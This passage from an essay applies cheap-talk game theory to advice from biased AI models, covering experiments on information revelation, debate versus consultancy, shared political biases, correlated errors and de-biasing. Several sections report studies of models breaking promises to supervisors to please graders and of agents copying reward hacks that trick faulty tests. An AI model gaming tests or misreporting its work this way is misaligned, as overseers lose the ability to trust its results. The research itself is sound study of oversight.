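Anyone who knows the bias can work out the true state from such a report. To measure how much the messages revealed, Hasani Balyani and colleagues divided the scale into twenty equal ranges and calculated what share of the information about the state's range each message carried. In the most informative equilibrium, that share is between 0.18 and 0.53, depending on the bias. The models' messages carried between 0.82 and 0.96, which is 1.8 to 4.5 times as much. The models revealed less when they were more biased, as the theory predicts, but they revealed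 nearly everything when the bias was smallest.

The amount of information was nearly the same whether the prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff or told it that honesty was important.

### What the models could do and didn't

Hasani Balyani and colleagues then told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, to test whether they could play it. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct equilibrium interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so less regularly. Given a bias of 0.04, GPT-5.5 placed boundaries at 0.1803 and 0.5118, close to the theoretical values of 0.18 and 0.51. The four older models, which lack this kind of reasoning, almost never named a correct interval.

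That doesn't show that the reasoning models worked out the equilibrium for themselves. The formula for the boundaries is standard and probably appears in their training data. As a check, the researchers gave them a number of intervals two above the maximum possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated the true intervals instead in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias. The other models did so in at most 2 per cent of theirs. GPT-5.5 mostly used labels such as "Interval 9" to match the number it had been given. It may be calculating the intervals or producing a plausible set for whatever number it receives.

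Telling the truth was not obviously a mistake either, because the statistical decision maker learned from all the messages how each model's reports related to the state and corrected for the bias. With such a decision maker, an expert who reveals everything does better than one who reports only intervals, just as the hawk would gain if he could commit to exact reports. When the researchers told the models the number of intervals, the models' own losses rose in 29 of 32 cases.

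The experiment doesn't show what these models would do when being vague benefits them, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues propose testing that next. A human reader who only partly corrects for exaggeration would reward a model for exaggerating more. The researchers also stated each model's bias as a number in the prompt, whereas a bias that comes from training may not be a constant amount, and the model may not be able to state it. They cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which agents learned the game by reinforcement, and those agents' messages did become less informative as the bias grew.

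### Subtracting a bias instead of adding an expert

If a model adds a constant to the truth and the minister knows the constant, she needs no second expert. When the constant is one and she hears "six", she sends five. The table compares the value of this kind of candour with the theory's predictions. The researchers report the models' typical losses, and subtracting b² from these gives approximately the decision maker's loss. The other two columns come from the formulas for a lone expert and for a hawk who speaks after an opposed dove.

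| Bias b | In battalions, out of 12 | Lone expert, equilibrium | Lone language model, as observed | Opposed pair in turn, best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.0033 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.0132 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.0263 | 0.0011 | 0.0003 |
| 0.12 | 1.44 | 0.0352 | 0.0019 | 0.0012 |

At a bias of 0.12, adding an opposed expert could reduce the minister's loss by up to 0.035 if the lone expert played the equilibrium. Given how the models behaved, even a perfect second expert could reduce it by only about 0.002. Her loss from consulting one model is also far below the 0.0144 she would suffer by letting the model decide, so she has no reason to delegate the decision either.

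A second model with an equal and opposite bias would also give her the right answer. If the first model's estimate is six and the second's is four, the average is five. She needs to know that the biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are. The second model then substitutes for knowing the size of the bias, and no longer serves to discourage the first from misreporting.

Measuring the bias from past cases is simpler than consulting a dove. If the bias is constant, the minister needs only one case in which the truth later came out. The bias is the difference between the report and what the border turned out to need. If the reports are somewhat noisy, she would want more cases.

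Suppose the minister has no such record and knows only that each model's bias is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to three battalions. If she consults one hawk and subtracts the average bias of one and a half, her typical error is 0.87 battalions. If she takes the midpoint between a hawk and a dove whose biases are independent, it falls to 0.61. Two hawks with independent biases do just as well if she subtracts one and a half from their average, so the gain comes from consulting a second model, not from its leaning the opposite way. The dove is better only if she has misjudged the models' average bias. If she subtracts one when the true average is two, the two hawks' estimate is still a battalion too high on average, while the hawk's and dove's biases still cancel out on average. The people in Vespa and Wilson's experiment made this mistake on the circle where both experts leaned the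 same way.

This works only while the models keep adding a constant. Once the minister subtracts one battalion, a hawk who wants six can get it by saying "seven". The laboratory advisers exaggerated more as they gained experience, and the four reasoning models understood the game well enough to see the same opportunity. When asked which action they and the decision maker would each want, they got both answers right 41 times out of 45.

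The researchers' program originally took the first number in each message as the report, so it read "Interval 7" as the value seven. This made GPT-5.5 appear to be drawing a single boundary, when its messages had given the equilibrium's seven intervals almost perfectly. The researchers found the error only by checking the raw text. A minister who relies on software to correct a biased adviser's reports could make the same mistake.

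### Consultancy and debate

Most questions people ask AI advisers don't have numerical answers, so a constant bias is hard to define or subtract. AI safety researchers have used a different setup to compare one biased expert with two. In *consultancy*, one expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half of the time, and a judge who knows less decides whether to believe the expert. In *debate*, two experts argue for opposite answers before the same judge.

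Experts with assigned sides are extremists, and in cheap talk the judge would learn nothing from them. But in these experiments the experts can give reasons and often quote a text, so they are closer to the two lawyers with the surveyor's report.

The early results favoured debate. Michael and colleagues (2023) used people as the experts and had them argue about stories that the judges could not read. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time with debate and 74 per cent with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the experts with language models and again hid the text from the judges. Language model judges were right 76 per cent of the time with debate and 48 per cent with neither the text nor any advice. Human judges were right 88 and 60 per cent of the time under the same conditions.

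Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate and consultancy on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images as well as hidden texts, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. Judges also did better with debate than without help when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. On the other tasks the results were mixed, and the judges sometimes did as well alone.

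Consultancy is a rather harsh test of a single expert. The consultant is assigned the wrong answer half of the time, so the judge can learn only from the arguments, not from which side the consultant takes. An ordinary adviser chooses which answer to defend, and a capable one usually chooses the right one. Kenton and colleagues also tested experts who chose their own sides. Judges accepted a wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy, so the second expert was still of some use as a check.

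Later work with human judges found similar results on contested public questions. Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with either one AI adviser (consultancy) or two arguing opposite sides (debate). Debate improved accuracy by 4 to 10 per cent over consultancy. It helped people with mainstream views most, though the sceptics also moved towards the truth.

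## When training gives AI experts the same bias

A minister looking for a dove among human advisers can seek somebody whose career has differed from the hawk's. Finding one among AI models may be harder, because developers train them on much of the same text and reward them for similar answers, and some train one model on another's output. If every available model favours large forces, her second adviser will also be a hawk, and she will learn no more from consulting two hawks in turn than from consulting the milder one alone.

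Two models can also agree on a wrong number without sharing a bias. Suppose the border needs five battalions and both recommend seven. If both favour large forces whatever the border needs, they have a *shared bias*. If neither favours large forces but both misread the same photograph, they have made a *correlated mistake*, and a different misreading may lead both to recommend too few. If one had the right number and dropped it after reading the other's answer, the cause is *convergence*.

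Shared bias does the most damage to the earlier results, because most of them require experts biased in different directions. These include the self-serving test, the convex hull condition, the rewards based on the gap between two agents, and the protection that opposed experts give against collusion.

Correlated mistakes don't change the experts' incentives. They even remove the problem that independent errors cause when experts report simultaneously, because honest experts who always make the same mistake never contradict each other. The minister would learn exactly what the experts believe, but would be wrong whenever they were wrong.

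The minister loses the benefit of a second adviser who might have evidence the first lacks. In the earlier photograph example, adding a dove to a mild hawk cut her loss from 0.0224 to 0.0058. If the dove has the photograph exactly when the hawk does, adding the dove cuts the loss only to 0.0208.

Convergence undermines arrangements in which one expert hears another, because a dove who repeats what the hawk has said is no check on him. Unlike the other two problems, it is easy to fix by collecting the reports separately.

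### What averaging removes

Write each expert's bias as bᵢ = c + dᵢ, where c is the part that all the experts share and dᵢ is the expert's own part. The average bias of n experts is then

c + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n.

The experts' individual biases partly cancel, but their shared bias c remains the same however many experts the minister consults. If c is one battalion and two experts' individual biases are plus and minus half a battalion, their total biases are 1.5 and 0.5 battalions. Both are hawks, and their average is still one battalion too many.

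The minister seldom knows the biases beforehand, so we can treat them as random draws. Let σ² be the variance of one expert's bias and ρ the correlation between any two experts' biases. The shared part has variance ρσ² and each own part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging divides only the own variance by n, so

variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the biases also have a nonzero mean m, that mean adds m² to the expected squared error however many experts she consults, unless she knows m and subtracts it.

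This variance matters when models candidly report the truth plus a constant, as the language models did in the cheap-talk experiment. When experts are strategic, what matters is whether they lean opposite ways. For normally distributed biases centred on zero,

probability that two experts are opposed = arccos(ρ)/π.

The formula can be derived by drawing two lines at an angle whose cosine is ρ and an arrow pointing in a random direction. The arrow's shadows on the two lines behave like the two biases. Their signs differ only when the arrow falls in one of two wedges, each as wide as the angle between the lines, so the probability of opposite biases is that angle divided by 180 degrees.

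| Correlation ρ | Variance of the average of 2 experts (one expert = 1) | Of 9 experts | Of any number, at best | Chance that two experts are opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 14% |

A larger panel is more likely to include at least one dove, but the chance rises slowly. At ρ = 0.5, the shared part of the bias, c, has the same variance as each expert's own part. All n experts are hawks only if −c is smaller than all n own parts. These n + 1 numbers come from the same distribution, so the chance that −c is the smallest is 1/(n + 1). The chance that all n experts lean the same way is therefore 2/(n + 1). For five models that is one in three, compared with one in sixteen if their biases were independent.

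These figures are for biases that average zero. If the average is one standard deviation above zero, even two independent experts have opposite biases only 27 per cent of the time.

### Leans that models share

The most direct test of whether models are biased in the same direction is *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, October 2026). It sent 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, requests for help with gaining power or taking it from somebody else, and counted the refusals. Some requests differed only in whether the American was the user or the person who would lose power.

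The models were biased against the United States when a user wanted to reduce another party's power. If the user wanted only to weaken the other party, the odds of refusal were 21 per cent lower when the target was American than when the user was American. If the user wanted to take the power for himself, the odds were 16 per cent lower. The developer's country made no detectable difference to this pattern, so a user who distrusts an American model and consults a Chinese one would get the same bias.

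The lean is small, however. When Martorell and colleagues compared the American side with the Chinese side, raw refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. They also sent the requests in eight languages. Each model refused much more often in some languages than in others, but the patterns differed between models and largely cancelled when averaged. In the notation above, the models' nationality bias has a visible shared part, c, while their language bias is mostly dᵢ.

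Models show a stronger common lean on political questionnaires. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare candidates, and set their answers beside those of 184 members of parliament. All the models fell in one narrow region left of the parliament's centre, wherever their developers were based. Agreement was 92.3 per cent among the leading models of 19 families, higher than the 88.6 per cent among politicians within a single party.

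Barmettler then had leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referenda, and their shared lean changed. Most now agreed most closely with centre and centre-right parties. Grok voted no on 94 per cent of the proposals and Mistral's model on 83 per cent, whether the proposals were progressive or conservative. The models matched the actual results between 60 and 98 per cent of the time. A minister who had used the questionnaire to measure the models' leanings would have been wrong about how they advise on a particular law.

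*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) also found mixed results. Nine models all leaned the same way on eight of 24 political topics, but at least one differed on each of the other 16. The overlap may grow with ability. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated the preferences of many models and found that they varied much less among the more capable ones.

### Leans that come from the grader

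Training can give models a shared aim unrelated to politics. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often automatic, scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A model may learn to aim for high scores instead of what the user or the developer wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They further trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, teaching some copies that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders valued honesty, and others the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.

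The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. Training on tasks that reward cheating had a similar effect on another model, gpt-oss-120b. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

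A user's two AI advisers might both be trying to satisfy graders that reward much the same things, such as finishing a task or looking right. The advisers could then disagree on policy and still share a reason to hide an unfinished analysis. Højmark and colleagues did not compare developers, and the o3 versions had not been through the safety training that released models get, so it remains unclear how far models on the market share this aim.

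A bias towards the user would be another one that all advisers shared, since each would tell users what they want to hear. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested for this on international conflicts. Stating the user's nationality changed the answers considerably, but rarely in a consistent direction. The net shift towards the user's country was slight, and statistically significant for only one model.

A bias can also pass from model to model through training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) prompted one model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on the numbers alone. The second model sometimes expressed a preference for cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on to a model instead of changing its original weights. If that is right, unrelated text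 poses less risk to developers who train in other ways, but a model trained on another's opinions can still learn them directly.

### Leans that differ

On some subjects, a model's responses depend heavily on who developed it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) gave ten models identical requests about political activity set in China, elsewhere or in a fictional country. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures, and found that each provider's censorship was mostly tailored to its domestic audience.

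Models from the same country differ too. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared how models described prominent people and found that moral judgements differed between regions, among American models, and when the same model was prompted in different languages. Chinese models also vary. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) includes a test of 19 models on 50 accurate claims critical of China. Ten treated those claims much like any other political topic, while censorship explained part of two Chinese developers' low scores.

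A minister with a question about Taiwan could probably find two models that lean opposite ways, but she could not count on that for a question about whether an American user should get help taking over a rival's firm. The correlation ρ depends on the subject as much as on the pair of models, so she would have to estimate it for the questions she asks.

### The same wrong answers

There are more studies of correlated mistakes than of shared bias because mistakes are easy to count when questions have known answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models erred on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, so the vote rejected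 a correct answer on about 14 per cent of them.

The variance formula gives a way to state how much a panel is worth. A panel of n experts with correlated errors is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated this number for nine models from seven families. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges. Any number of similar models could never be worth more than about 2.6.

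The panel of nine models was right on 72.0 per cent of items, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent judges of the same quality would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Kohli attributes only about 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall to some items being harder for everyone.

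*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Averaging the three forecasts leaves a mean overestimate of 11 points. By the variance formula, it lowers the mean squared error only to 0.150, compared with 0.161 for the best model alone and 0.084 for human forecasters on the site the questions came from.

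The 0.77 figure somewhat overstates the overlap. Two forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads make identical errors by this measure, although neither is mistaken. The models were also old by 2026.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two of the 349 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random guesses. On the other leaderboard, which had 71 models, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent.

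Accurate models overlapped more than weak ones, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate. If a minister has a third model choose between her two advisers, it may therefore choose the one most like itself.

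AI models that share a bias from training can still differ in useful ways. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models and used 160 past questions to fit a weight for each model. On 94 later questions, the weighted combination beat every single model and every simple average. Much of the information was in how the models disagreed.

Fitted weights can cancel biases that point in the same direction, which averaging cannot do. Suppose two candid hawks have biases of one and two battalions, and the minister knows only that the second bias is always twice the first. When the border needs five battalions, they report six and seven. She can double the first report and subtract the second to get five, and this method removes the biases whatever their size. But it also magnifies the hawks' random errors. If those errors are independent and have equal variance, her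 estimate has five times that variance, while an average would have half of it.

Similar answers to open-ended requests are weaker evidence of shared bias than similar mistakes are. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put 100 such requests to 25 models and found that different models' answers were 71 to 82 per cent similar on a scale that compares meanings. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that answers to the same prompt score high on that scale even when they express different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs of answers with different ideas passed the threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used for convergence. Some effect remained, since the pairs from Jiang and colleagues' study passed two to three times as often, and four in five of the newer models' metaphors about time still compared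 it to a river. But a metaphor has no right answer and serves nobody's interest, so these results are evidence about the advisers' training more than about their bias.

A user who doesn't know the right answers can still check for correlated mistakes by seeing whether the advisers disagree too rarely. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often independent advisers should disagree. If 20 advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, at least two will dissent on 61 per cent of questions, even though the majority is almost always right. If a panel's members disagree far less often than this, either the questions are easy or the members tend to make the same mistakes.

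### Agents that copy each other

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied convergence in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents wrote programs for problems that each included a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the only way to pass was to write code that tricked it, which the instructions forbade. Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, and 94 per cent cheated when it showed a cheat that had passed, compared with 4 per cent when it showed only honest work.

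Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat in the record, 59 of 172 agents cheated after reading it. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes. This suggests the agents were copying what they had just read, not that their goals had changed for good.

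The agents also learned from the record how to pass the test, so copying code that works is not quite the same as adopting a colleague's opinion. Models differed too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied far more readily than its OpenAI rival.

Dissent helped most when it came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 cheated after one honest agent posted a warning, and two cheated after a second warning. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. An opposed adviser would likewise do best to object before the minister shows which answer she prefers.

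Keeping advisers apart prevents the copying, but then the hawk can no longer respond to the dove. The minister has to use the rules for simultaneous reports, which require more of her when the reports conflict.

### Looking for a dove among other makers

Switching to a different company's model is the easiest remedy for correlated mistakes, but it helps little. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than models from different companies, but by only 6.6 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2.2 on the other. Accuracy mattered more. On the second leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 points more often. A user who switches companies but uses only the most accurate models therefore loses much of the variety. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric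 Judges* (2026) describes errors that stayed correlated even between language models and another kind of AI judge from a different vendor.

Different training data should help more, but the evidence is indirect. Spiro found that human forecasters' errors from before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors across five subjects. Five subjects are very few, but the finding fits the idea that models pick up their leanings from human writing. Goel and colleagues found that the growing overlap among capable models was stronger in those further trained to follow instructions, so changing the training text alone may not be enough.

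A user can reach different parts of the training text by asking in another language. Of the five prompting methods compared in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, this one changed the models' stance most. But different models may shift together. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), the balance of three models' answers about the war in Ukraine changed in a similar pattern with the language of the question. This may help the minister, since she could get a pair with different leanings by asking one model in two languages.

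### Training a dove

Developers could also create the opposition on purpose. Højmark and colleagues did so, in effect, while checking their method. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please users, and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. They then taught every copy new, conflicting preferences held by the three parties, such as which of two equivalent ways of writing a loop each party liked. On short programming tasks, every copy followed the party it had been trained to please. Since the preferences were new, the copies could not have been repeating behaviour from their earlier training, and each had acquired something like an aim.

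How precisely the developer must train the second model depends on how the minister will use the two models. If she averages their candid reports, the biases must cancel. If both models start with a bias of +1 battalion, the developer must shift the second by exactly two, to −1. A shift of four would make the average one battalion too low. But a developer who knew the shared bias that accurately could tell her to subtract it, and she would not need the second model.

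If the models are strategic and the dove speaks first, the developer can safely overshoot, because the size of the dove's bias does not matter as long as the shift exceeds the shared bias. But the models still share any aim that the training leaves unchanged. A hawk and a dove trained to disagree about battalions may still both aim to please the same grader.

### Assigning a side

Telling a model which side to take takes fewer resources than training it to take that side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructed each debater to defend an assigned statement, even if it conflicted with the debater's prior knowledge, and never to concede. That ban would make the right of reply useless in the cheap-talk models, because a dove's refusal to concede reveals nothing if the dove is never allowed to concede.

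Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, examined whether assigning a model a side changes more than the arguments it makes. They recorded four models' positions on moral and other contested questions, and kept 145 questions that each model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated, sometimes for the position they had given and sometimes against it.

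The models won more often when they argued for their own position. If the assignment had replaced their view, they should have won equally often on either side, so they seem to have kept some of their original view. However, the judge was also a language model and may have been easier to persuade of views that language models tend to share. When another model compared arguments directly, it rated those against the debater's own position as better, especially in clarity and relevance.

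Carro and colleagues let the models choose a side and described a judge whose outlook conflicted with their own view. The models tended to choose the judge's side. Two advisers who are free to choose their sides might therefore both agree with the minister.

Suppose a minister is deciding how many battalions to send to the border, and one adviser is a hawk. If advisers can cite documents, a second adviser assigned to argue for a smaller force is useful as long as she looks for the evidence that the hawk left out, even if she doesn't care how many battalions go. In cheap talk, where advisers can't back up their claims with evidence, the minister learns from her only because she actually prefers a smaller force. Instructing a model to argue the other side therefore doesn't give it an opposing bias if the instruction changes its arguments but not its preferences.

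## Reducing one expert's bias compared with adding an opposed one

A developer who can train a dove to oppose the hawk can also train the hawk to be unbiased. This section compares the two remedies by the minister's loss. Crawford and Sobel studied a single expert, and Krishna and Morgan studied a pair, but they did not ask how far a lone expert's bias would have to fall before he served the minister as well as the pair. The comparisons below are new calculations from their formulas.

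### The cut in bias that matches an opposed pair

Suppose again that the hawk wants one battalion too many, so b = 1/12. If the hawk only advises the minister, her loss is 0.028 and her typical error is two battalions. If she lets him decide, her loss is 0.007 and her typical error is one battalion. If a dove speaks before the hawk and all three follow the most informative equilibrium, her loss is 0.0004 and her typical error is about a quarter of a battalion.

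A hawk who decides leaves her with a loss equal to the square of his bias. To match the pair, he would need a new bias b′ such that

b′² = 2b³/3,

which comes to 0.24 battalions. De-biasing would have to shrink his bias 4.2-fold. A hawk who only advises leaves her with a loss of about b′/3, so he would need b′ = 2b³. That is 1/72 of a battalion, a 72-fold cut. If a battalion has 720 soldiers, the hawk can want 170 soldiers too many if he decides, but only ten too many if he advises.

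The less biased the hawk, the larger the proportional cut in his bias needed to match an opposed pair. For a hawk who wants three battalions too many, the cut is 2.4-fold if he decides and about eightfold if he advises. For one who wants 0.3 too many, the cuts are 7.7-fold and 800-fold. But the minister's loss from letting that second hawk decide is only 0.0006, so adding an opposed expert could help her very little.

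Letting the expert decide looks so good partly because the hawk makes only one kind of decision and always errs by the same amount. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that when an AI's values differ from the human's, handing it every decision requires near-perfect alignment. The 4.2-fold figure is therefore a guide for narrow, familiar decisions, not for a general assistant.

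### When the pair falls short

The pair's loss of 0.0004 depends on the two experts leaning opposite ways. Suppose the minister appoints two advisers and learns their biases before she asks them anything, and one time in ten both turn out to be hawks. She then does no better than she would with one of them, and her loss is 0.028. Her average loss is

0.9 × 0.0004 + 0.1 × 0.0278 = 0.0031,

eight times the loss from a pair that is always opposed. A hawk who decides matches this after a 1.5-fold cut, from one surplus battalion to two thirds of one.

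The table gives the cuts that match this and other outcomes, all for biases of one battalion.

| What the minister gets from two experts | Her loss | Matching cut if a lone expert advises | Matching cut if a lone expert decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed, speaking in turn, most informative equilibrium | 0.0004 | 72-fold | 4.2-fold |
| The same, but both are hawks one time in ten | 0.0031 | 9-fold | 1.5-fold |
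| Opposed, reporting together, 1989 committee equilibrium | 0.0031 | 9-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Opposed, each drawing one line | 0.0161 | 1.6-fold | none needed |

The second row slightly understates the benefit of a pair. A minister who can let a lone hawk decide can also let one of her two experts decide when both turn out to be hawks. Her average loss is then 0.0010, and the matching cut in a single expert's bias is 2.6-fold.

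If the decision-maker can't delegate to either expert when both are hawks, she does better to let a single hawk decide, without de-biasing, once the chance that both are hawks exceeds 24 per cent. Two experts with independent biases that average zero lean the same way half the time. She therefore has to choose a dove deliberately, which is harder with AI experts because they often share a bias.

The same threshold applies to the choice of equilibrium. Even if the experts are always opposed, letting the hawk decide is better if more than 24 per cent of the time the decision maker learns only what he would have told her alone. The laboratory evidence is not reassuring, since a second opinion did not make the decision makers any better informed.

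Mistaking a hawk for a dove can do little damage. Suppose the minister consults two hawks and is wrongly sure that the first is a dove. Both claim one battalion too many and she believes them, so the hawks in effect decide for her, and her loss is about 0.007. If she had recognised both as hawks and kept the decision to herself, they would have gone back to vague reports, and her loss would have been 0.028.

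### Costs that the models leave out

The formulas leave out the second expert's fee and the minister's time. Suppose an error of one battalion costs the country £1 million, and the cost grows with the square of the error. Letting the hawk decide then costs £1 million per decision, and consulting the opposed pair costs about £56,000. If a developer first halves the hawk's bias, letting him decide costs £250,000. The dove is then worth at most £194,000 per decision, and the minister should do without her if her fee and the time spent listening to her come to more than that. For someone asking an AI model which washing machine to buy, the gain from a second answer may well be worth less than the few minutes spent reading it.

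De-biasing a model is a one-time cost, while a second expert adds a cost to every consultation. If de-biasing costs as much as 10,000 consultations with a second model and reduces the loss equally, it becomes cheaper after 10,000 decisions. This favours de-biasing for a model with millions of users and a second expert for a rare decision, such as whether to send troops.

Users can seldom choose to de-bias an expert, because they can't retrain the models they consult. A developer may also not want to remove a bias that earns it money, as with the drug companies. A user can still add a second model, let the first one decide, or correct its answers. When an AI expert reports the truth plus a constant, as the language models did in the cheap-talk experiment, correcting its answers leaves so little loss that neither de-biasing the expert nor adding an opposed one could reduce it much further.

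### When one remedy makes the other more valuable

Adding a dove can raise or lower the value of de-biasing the hawk, depending on the hawk's initial bias. The table shows how much the minister's loss falls when a developer halves the hawk's bias.

| Hawk's bias, in battalions | Hawk alone, advising | Hawk alone, deciding | Hawk speaking after a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 6 to 3 | 0 | 0.0208 | 0.0729 |
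| From 3 to 1.5 | 0.0469 | 0.0469 | 0.0091 |
| From 1.5 to 0.75 | 0.0168 | 0.0117 | 0.0011 |

A hawk who wants six more battalions than the border needs is an extremist, and if the dove is also an extremist, the minister learns nothing from consulting both. Reducing the hawk's bias to three battalions still leaves him useless as a lone adviser. But if he then speaks after the dove, the minister learns the exact number needed whenever it is below six, and most of her loss disappears. The two remedies are complements here, since neither adding the dove nor de-biasing the hawk would achieve much alone.

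When the hawk's bias is below three battalions, reducing it and adding a dove become substitutes. Consulting both experts already removes most of the loss, so making the hawk less biased adds little. Cutting the hawk's bias from three battalions to one and a half is worth five times as much to a minister who has no dove as to a minister who has one.

If the first expert has a right of reply, the pair can reveal everything as long as their two biases add up to six battalions or less. A hawk who wants four too many and a dove who wants three too few have a total of seven. Reducing either bias by one battalion brings them within the limit, so the developer can work on whichever expert is easier to train. Further de-biasing gains the minister nothing in the fully revealing equilibrium.

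Without a right of reply, only the second speaker's bias matters, so reducing the first speaker's bias doesn't help and can do harm. Suppose the dove, who speaks first, wants one battalion too few. A developer tries to make her unbiased but leaves her wanting a quarter of a battalion too many. Her bias is a quarter as large as before, but she is now a hawk. Consulting two hawks is no better than consulting the milder one alone, so the minister's loss rises from 0.0004 to 0.0068. This harm occurs only if the minister has to make the decision herself. If she can let the former dove decide, the minister's loss is about 0.0004, the same as with the original pair.

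Aiming to leave a small bias instead of none reduces this risk but does not remove it. If the developer aims to leave the dove wanting a quarter of a battalion too few, and the result typically misses that target by a quarter of a battalion either way, there is about a 16 per cent chance that she becomes a hawk.

Training can also turn two models biased in the same direction into opposed ones. Suppose one model wants half a battalion too many and another wants one and a half too many. If the minister consults them in turn, her loss is 0.0139, the same as if she consulted the milder one alone. If a developer shifts both towards smaller forces by the same amount, anywhere between half a battalion and one and a half, the milder model becomes a dove and the other remains a hawk. With the milder one speaking last, the minister's loss is at most 0.00005, provided she knows the new biases. The developer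 can choose any shift within that one-battalion range, whereas with a lone model any error in the shift would remain as bias.

### A lower average bias and more doubt about the rest

So far the minister has known exactly what bias the training left. In practice a developer may know that a new training method reduces bias on average without knowing how biased the resulting model is. Bergemann and colleagues model this problem for an AI agent that makes the decision itself. If its bias has mean m and variance σ², the expected loss is

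E[b²] = m² + σ².

The variance measures the developer's uncertainty about the bias. Suppose training lowers the hawk's average bias from one battalion to half a battalion. If the remaining uncertainty σ is above 0.87 battalions, the minister is worse off than before, because 0.5² + 0.87² is about 1. Even if training brings the average bias to zero, letting the hawk decide is as good as consulting the opposed pair only if σ is below 0.24 battalions.

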